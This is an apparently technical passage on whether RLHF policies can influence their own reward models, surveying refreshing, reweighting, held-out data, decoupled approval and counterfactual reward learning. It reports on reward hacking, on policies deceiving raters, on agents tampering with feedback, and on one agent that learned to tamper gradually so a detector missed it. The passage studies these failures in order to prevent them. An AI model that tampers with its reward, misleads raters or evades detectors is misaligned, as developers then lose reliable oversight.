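Combining reward models also limits the policy's influence on its reward. If each of $k$ models trains on its own batch and the policy trains on their average score, the newest model contributes only $1/k$ of that score. Taking the lowest score is stricter because, if all the models use the same scale, adding a new one can lower an output's score but can't raise it. Persuading raters to overrate an output then couldn't raise its score above what the older models allow. The policy could still benefit from hiding a weakness so that the new model doesn't lower the score. Wolf and colleagues tested this method as a remedy for overoptimisation, not for steering.

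### What a fixed rater leaves out

The gold model in these experiments had fixed parameters and no memory of earlier outputs, so the policy's outputs could not change how the gold model judged later ones. The experiments therefore test whether new labels correct a reward model that has seen too few examples of the policy's current outputs, but not whether new labels help when the policy can mislead raters or change what they want.

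If a policy deceived raters in round two, accumulating reward data would keep those misleading labels in the pool indefinitely. Replacing the data would drop them, but the next reward model would then depend entirely on the newest policy's outputs, which might be just as deceptive. Averaging over old data would help only if the older labels were more accurate than the new ones.

Wolf and colleagues didn't measure whether any policy changed its reward model in its own favour, so their results are about performance, not incentives. They justify using a small policy partly by the earlier finding that policy size hardly affected overoptimisation. That finding came from experiments without refreshing, so it doesn't show how a larger policy's influence would build up over several rounds.

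They also suggest that a performatively stable reward model would no longer be overoptimised, because it would still fit the outputs of the policy trained on it. But that policy could still be bad, as in the worked example about detail, where the stable point had a true utility of zero. Wolf and colleagues add that refreshing may never reach a stable point, because policy training can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in outputs.

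### Reweighting old labels

Another option is to change how much each old comparison counts without collecting new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a statistical technique called importance weighting. The original policy $\pi_0$ wrote all the answers, but the reward model now has to score answers from a later policy $\pi_i$. They multiply each comparison's loss by

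$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Suppose the later policy is four times as likely as the original to write each of two detailed answers. The comparison between them then gets a weight of 4 × 4 = 16. The label's probability cancels out of the weight because the raters would judge the same pair the same way. With enough data, the reweighted loss matches the loss on comparisons between the later policy's own answers.

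This matters most when the reward model is too simple to be accurate on all answers, like the one that could only reward more detail. Even unlimited labels on $\pi_0$'s answers would give the best fit for those answers rather than for the current policy's.

Ackermann and colleagues divide policy training into stages and refit the reward model with new weights before each stage after the first. They also measure the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the original policy. They use a gold reward model to label the data and to compare the trained policies' answers with reference answers.

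| Policy and task | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, two stages | Win rate, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

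The first row is an average over three random seeds, while the other rows come from single runs. The method also raised the win rate, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both rater and judge. It needed no new labels and took about a fifth longer than ordinary training.

It isn't clear, though, that the weights explain the improvement. In a separate test with one seed, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, reached 67.5%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without refitting the reward model.

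The weights were also almost equal in practice. Exact importance weights can vary so much that a few comparisons dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. This reduces a weight of 16 to 1.003 and a weight of a million to 1.014. A power of 0.03 kept more of the variation but didn't improve the results. They didn't test a power of zero, which would give every comparison the same weight. The rest of the gain could therefore come from switching to a newly trained reward model, whose errors might differ from those the policy had learned to exploit.

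With reweighting, a policy can also influence the next reward model when the data is frozen. The policy can't add outputs or alter labels, but its probabilities determine how much each old comparison counts. If it stopped asking about allergies, exact weights would make comparisons containing such questions count for less. Ordinary updates give the policy no credit for this effect, and the flattened weights make it very small.

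### Updating the reward model without new labels

Other methods add the policy's outputs to the data but use models to label them. Lang and colleagues mark the answer a policy gives most often as the better one, refit the reward model, and then restart the policy from its original weights. In their tests with simulated raters, the win rate rose from 46.8% to 50.2%. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons. On summaries with the smallest Pythia model, it averaged 57.1%, but the result varied widely between seeds.

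*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model continually while the policy trains. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and an added component of the reward model predicts their average score. The method labels answers that score well above this prediction as good and those well below it as bad, and drops many of those in between. It then updates the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart, and trains the policy on the updated scores.

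No outside rater checks the new labels. If the reward model overrates long answers, it is more likely to put them in the good group, and the update can raise their scores further. Still, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It reached 76.4% with extra training on fixed comparisons and 76.5% with the same method and a frozen policy, so the changing policy seems to have supplied somewhat more useful examples. But the differences are small, and the benchmarks don't directly test the reward model on its own policy's outputs.

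The method's accuracy also depends heavily on how it separates good answers from bad ones. When Wang and colleagues used the group's actual average score instead of the learned prediction, accuracy fell to 68.6%. They got the best policy by training a new one on the improved reward model. It won 54.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, against 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the reward model and 51.7% for ordinary training. This fits the finding that restarts are robust, although the advantage over the existing policy was less than a percentage point.

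*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is more pessimistic about labels that a system supplies for itself, arguing that the system still needs outside human preferences to stop it exploiting its own reward signal. It also warns that updating the policy and its evaluator together may only lead to a less visible form of reward hacking.

In *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, the scores of generated videos drifted further from those of real ones when the reward model stayed fixed. Updating the reward model along with the generator kept the gap near zero. But *CoRe* notes that a generated video with the same score as a real one may not match its quality, particularly if the reward model can't distinguish good videos from bad ones. The paper therefore adds a separate term that pulls the features of generated videos towards those of preferred real ones.

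Developers can also keep the reward model as the main signal and correct its scores with a separate system. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads the policy's training outputs and writes rules against the exploits it finds. A judge then checks later outputs against those rules, and violations lower the reward. This lets developers respond to new exploits without collecting comparisons, but it also gives the policy another way to influence its future reward, because its outputs determine which rules are written. Training the policy on later reward could therefore favor exploits that the rule-writing model is likely to miss over obvious ones that would trigger a new rule.

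## Held-out and independently sourced reward data

Developers can train the reward model on comparisons that don't come from the policy or from people who have used it, or they can hold out some comparisons to check the reward model. They may call such data independent, but the effect depends on what is independent of the policy: the prompts, the outputs, the raters or the reward model's base model.

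### What each kind of independence blocks

A policy influences its next reward model by determining which outputs raters can compare and which traits occur together in those outputs, and by changing how raters judge them. The table shows which of these influences each kind of independence prevents.

| What is independent of the policy | Which outputs raters compare | Which traits occur together | How raters judge |
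|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Open | Open | Open |
| Outputs | Closed | Closed | Open if raters use the policy elsewhere |
| Raters | Open | Open | Closed to lasting changes, open to tricks within an answer |
| The reward model's base | Open | Open | Open |

New prompts do little to make reward data independent of the policy, because the policy still writes the answers. They mainly stop it from shaping its own prompts through earlier turns of a chat. *Alignment Tampering* trained a model to favor the word "AI" mostly when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". The bias survived a change of prompts because that phrase is so common. The model used the word in 42.4% of answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of answers to prompts without it.

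Using outputs from other models closes two of the routes by which a policy can influence its reward model, provided those models didn't learn from the policy's outputs. The policy can still influence the labels if the raters talk to it every day and have come to share its views.

Raters who have never used the policy can't have grown used to it, but they may still be fooled by an answer with a dead link. They also lose their independence as they work, because several hundred comparisons of the policy's outputs give them plenty of exposure to it. Developers therefore need to keep recruiting new raters.

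A reward model built on a different base model still trains on the same labels, so the policy's outputs can influence it by all the same routes. It may make different mistakes, though. If warmth and emojis always occur together in the training data, a reward model built on one base may reward warmth, while one built on another may reward emojis. Disagreement between the two would then be a useful warning, but agreement would be weak evidence that both are right.

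### What outside comparisons miss

Combining other models' outputs with unexposed raters closes all three routes, but then nobody labels the policy's own mistakes. If the policy starts citing sources in a way that no other model does, comparisons between other models' outputs can't show whether raters like it.

Bai and colleagues collected nearly all their comparisons from models with 52 billion parameters, but they also trained much smaller policies against the resulting reward models. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved, so comparisons from other models can be useful. However, training was less stable for the small policies, which the researchers thought was probably because their outputs differed from the reward models' training data.

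Reward data can also fail to cover the behaviour that training leads to. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, workers picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply looks like. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the data, where the comparisons gave little guidance.

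Developers could instead ask unexposed raters to compare the policy's answers with edited copies that lack a suspicious trait. This would supply the contrast the policy's outputs no longer provide, but it works only for traits somebody has thought to edit out.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Choosing an unrelated base model for the reward model can also make the policy worse. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on a new benchmark and tested how well the scores predicted performance in use. The scores correlated strongly with best-of-$N$ sampling performance. For PPO training, a high score was a helpful signal but didn't guarantee a good policy, because results could get significantly worse when the reward model and policy came from different lineages.

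This finding concerns reward models used to train the policy. A team could still train with a matched reward model and audit with an unrelated one, because the policy never has to learn from the unrelated model's scores. Better results from a matched reward model don't show that the policy has less influence over it.

The finding also complicates other benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well one small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, performs with each of them, and compares that ranking with their benchmark accuracy. Using the same policy throughout makes it easier to attribute differences to the reward models. But if lineage matters, the ranking after PPO may partly reflect how well each reward model suits a Qwen policy.

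### Related AI judges

An AI judge can favour a policy even if it has never seen that policy's outputs before. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges related to the model whose writing a policy learned from. The judge and that model may be the same model, belong to the same family, or be related by inheritance, meaning that one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs.

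The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these students against each other. Their score is a student's win rate with its related judge minus its average win rate across both judges, divided by that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons with its related judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

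| Models that wrote the training data and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score depends on how much the two judges disagree, so the near-zero scores in the last row could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly or that they share the same irrelevant preference. Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the proportion of model-written training data and particularly affected subjective questions. The smallest student models got the highest scores, perhaps because they mostly picked up surface features such as formatting.

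These judges didn't change during the experiment, so it shows shared preferences rather than a policy's influence on its rater. But a released policy can influence its own rater if developers train a future judge on its outputs. A team that wants independent AI raters therefore has to know what data those raters were trained on, which many developers don't disclose.

### Decoupled approval

Developers can also change which behaviour receives feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that can interfere with every source of its feedback. In their method, the agent receives feedback on one action while taking another.

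1. In situation $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, an action $a$ to take and a query $k$ to ask about.
2. It takes $a$. This leads to a new situation $s'$ and may disturb the feedback.
3. A supervisor rates how good $k$ would have been in situation $s$. Call this approval $\delta(s,k)$. The agent receives $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the disturbance.
4. The update changes the probability of $k$, not $a$, in proportion to the approval received.

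With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

The disturbance depends on $a$, which the agent drew separately from $k$. Its average contribution is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

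The last factor is zero because probabilities must add up to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely.

Suppose an agent can work, which gets an approval score of 1, or press a button, which gets 0 but adds 10 to any score the agent receives. Ordinary training gives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so the agent learns to press. Under decoupled approval, if the agent presses half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the approval score for either action. Working then scores 6 and pressing scores 5, so training favours working by the correct margin of 1.

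The proof assumes that the disturbance adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandizing, raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose that pressing the button also adds 4 points to the approval of pressing. If the agent presses with probability $p$, pressing gains $4p$ on average. This outweighs the one-point advantage of working when $p$ is above a quarter, so a self-aggrandizing action would spread if it were common but die out if it were rare. The researchers suspect that their method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

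The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
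| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval results in the table come from policy-gradient agents. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Training on approval of single steps, without decoupling, already gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks.

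In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. The experiment therefore tests the method with a nearly ideal supervisor that doesn't tire and can't be persuaded. They add that people may find decoupled feedback harder to give, because they have to imagine what an action would have led to.

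In a chat pipeline, developers could draw two replies at each turn, continue the conversation with one and have the user rate the other. A reply that made the user give higher ratings to everything would then earn no reward for doing so. However, the user has to read the second reply to rate it, and reading flattery can be enough to sway the rating. A reply that persuades users to like replies of its own kind is self-aggrandizing in the way that the proof excludes.

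Comparing outputs in pairs already removes much of the problem that decoupling solves, because a rater who is equally generous to both outputs doesn't change the gap between them. The policy still generates the rated replies, so it determines which outputs raters see and which traits occur together.

### Counterfactual reward learning

Another design bases the reward on feedback to behaviour that the trained policy didn't choose. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the reward was written an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If it will be written in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if the agent is told to maximise the reward that people *would have* written had they never turned it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

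Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same approach. It works as follows.

1. Choose a fixed default policy, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, that should have little effect on people's judgement.
2. Learn how people's feedback depends on what a policy does.
3. Predict what feedback $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ would have received in the same environment.
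4. Infer a reward function from that predicted feedback.
5. Train the agent to maximise this reward through its actual behaviour.

In the notation used earlier for the child and the parents, where $h$ is a complete history, the probability of reward function $R$ in environment $\mu$ becomes

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_{\text{safe}},\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The policy under training doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it can't change the result. This makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable.

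Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, that it gives no information about how the world works, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in place. The prediction in step 3 also requires feedback to follow stable rules that the agent can learn. Under these conditions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. This can still cause harm, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogates a user about her preferences.

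Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a grid where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward, while standing on certain squares lets the agent change it. An ordinary agent would set the rewards so that rocks and diamonds both count, and collect both. If $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ goes to the user and stays there, a counterfactual agent predicts that the user would ask for diamonds, and collects those. They worked out this behaviour from the definitions and didn't train an agent.

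Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the grid with the money and the stethoscope, using a default policy that walked straight to the mother. The standard agent wasted steps, avoided the question or asked the wrong parent in three tests, and the counterfactual agent learned the best possible behaviour in all three. This is partly true by construction, because the researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer, and the default policy already made her answer the reward. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a counterfactual reward, but it doesn't show how to choose a good default policy.

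For a language model, the default could be the original policy, $\pi_0$. Developers could keep a random group of users on $\pi_0$ and collect their comparisons, so they wouldn't have to predict all the feedback it would receive. These comparisons would show people's preferences without direct exposure to later policies, although the group might still read those policies' outputs elsewhere.

A reward model trained only on comparisons of $\pi_0$'s outputs would, like one trained on frozen data, have to grade text unlike its training data. To address this, the developers could ask people from the control group to judge the new policy's outputs. The reward would then reflect unexposed people's preferences about current outputs, but the policy would again determine which outputs are judged, so it could influence the reward model through two of the three routes.

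The method also ignores good changes. Suppose users learn from the policy that antibiotics don't cure colds. Feedback from people who never had that conversation would still favour the wrong advice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may disregard a real update that wouldn't have happened under the default policy.

### Splitting the comparisons in two

Holding data out is much simpler than either design. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They trained policies against the "train" reward models and used the "test" reward models only to score those policies. The policies and test reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

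The scores from the training and test reward models agreed closely at first. Later in training, the test score fell below the training score, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model it trained against. Larger reward models were more robust to this. Bai and colleagues warned that the results weren't conclusive, because the two reward models might fail in the same way.

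Write $U$ for an output's true utility, $b$ for an error that both reward models share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors they don't:

$$r_{\text{train}}=U+b+e_1,\qquad r_{\text{test}}=U+b+e_2$$

The gap between the scores is $e_1-e_2$, because the shared error $b$ cancels. If the true score is $U=1$ and the errors are $b=2$, $e_1=1$ and $e_2=0$, the train reward model gives 4 points and the test reward model gives 3. The gap is 1 point, although the train reward model overestimates the true score by 3.

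A random split makes shared errors likely because both halves contain the same kinds of outputs, labeled by the same raters. If the policy's better answers tend to mention "AI", they will do so in both halves. Detecting shared errors requires held-out data from a different source.

Held-out data can also come from a different time period than the training data. The reward models for Meta's social chat models were much less accurate on the next month's comparisons, a drop that a random split of one month's data would not have shown.

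Public benchmarks draw on sources outside the pipeline. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unpublished requests from real users, and the answers come from 20 models or from people. Malik and colleagues also checked that the prompts didn't overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. One part of the benchmark contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model loses points there if it strongly prefers one correct answer to another, so this part directly tests for arbitrary preferences. But a high overall score doesn't show that a reward model is accurate on the outputs of one particular policy.

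### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out score is a fair estimate only while nobody uses it to make choices. Suppose ten checkpoints each beat a set of reference answers 60% of the time. Developers estimate each win rate from 400 comparisons, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. If they pick the checkpoint with the highest estimate, that estimate will probably be above 60% because of chance.

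If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best of 10 checkpoints looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 100 looks about 2.5 standard deviations better. The chosen checkpoint would therefore appear to win about 64% of comparisons in the first case and 66% in the second. The effect is smaller if the checkpoints share noise, for example because they answer the same prompts. Reusing one held-out set every month has much the same effect as comparing more candidates at once.

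Fresh comparisons of the chosen checkpoint remove this kind of inflation, but they don't correct a test reward model's own errors. If the model overrates long answers, choosing checkpoints by its score will favour long answers no matter how many prompts it grades. Using the test reward model this way makes it part of training, though it exerts much less pressure than the policy updates do.

Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode in which a separate agent that hadn't trained against it tampered. When they then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it. They suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. However, if developers reject one agent and keep training until another passes, they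 begin to select for agents that evade the detector.

If the held-out raters also use each new policy before judging it, choosing the version they like best may favor policies that have a lasting influence on them, as it may in long tests on live users. Developers can limit both problems by setting aside a final set of prompts and raters, using it once, and then replacing it.

### A worked audit

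Suppose a team trains a policy for three rounds and compares each version with the same reference answers. The policy's win rate, as scored by the refreshed reward model, rises from 60% to 75%. In each round, a new panel of people who have never used the policy also judges 400 pairs, and the win rate from their judgments stays at 60%.

Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. With 400 comparisons, the panel's 95% margin of error is about five points, and choosing the luckiest of 100 checkpoints would add only about six points to an estimate based on that many comparisons. Instead, the reward model may be overrating the policy's outputs, exposure to the policy may have changed the raters who label the training data, or those raters may come from a group whose tastes always differed from the panel's. In the last case, the two figures could still start out equal and diverge as the policy learned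 what the training raters liked.

The most useful next step is to give the same round-three pairs to the training raters, without telling them which model wrote which answer. The team also needs a control group from the same pool of raters. Ideally, the team would have randomly assigned the control raters before the first round to label only the original policy's outputs. The table shows the result to expect under the simplest form of each explanation.

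| Explanation | Training raters | Control raters | New panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model overrates the outputs | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Exposure to the policy changed the raters | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| The pool of raters always had different tastes | 75% | 75% | 60% |

Results in between would suggest a mixture. A team without a control group could ask the training raters to judge their round-one pairs again. Different answers would show that the raters' judgement had shifted, but practice at the task could also have caused the shift.

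If all three groups give 60%, the team still has to find the source of the reward model's error. It could retrain the reward model from the same starting point, replacing the comparisons from later policies with an equal number from other models, labelled by the same raters. If the new reward model also gives about 75%, the error probably doesn't depend on the policy's contribution to the data, and the policy has only exploited it. If the estimate falls to 60%, the policy's outputs probably helped to create the error. The team could then use edited pairs to identify the trait responsible.

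If only the training raters say 75%, they may have been misled or may have learned something useful. The team could have them check the facts and open the links before judging again. If their figure then fell to 60%, that would suggest they had been misled. If their answers didn't change, the team could tell the new panel what the training raters had learned from using the policy. If the panel's figure then rose to 75%, that would suggest the policy had improved in ways that newcomers couldn't see.

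None of these comparisons tests for an incentive, because a policy can mislead raters or distort its reward model by accident. To test for one, the team would have to train two sets of policies with the same prompts, starting weights and current reward model. Each policy's comparisons would train the reward model that later scores it in the first set, and a different policy's reward model in the second. The team would use the same update and selection rules for both sets and measure how far each policy's comparisons shift a newly trained reward model in its favour. A consistently larger shift in the first set would be evidence of an incentive, while equal shifts would point to drift.
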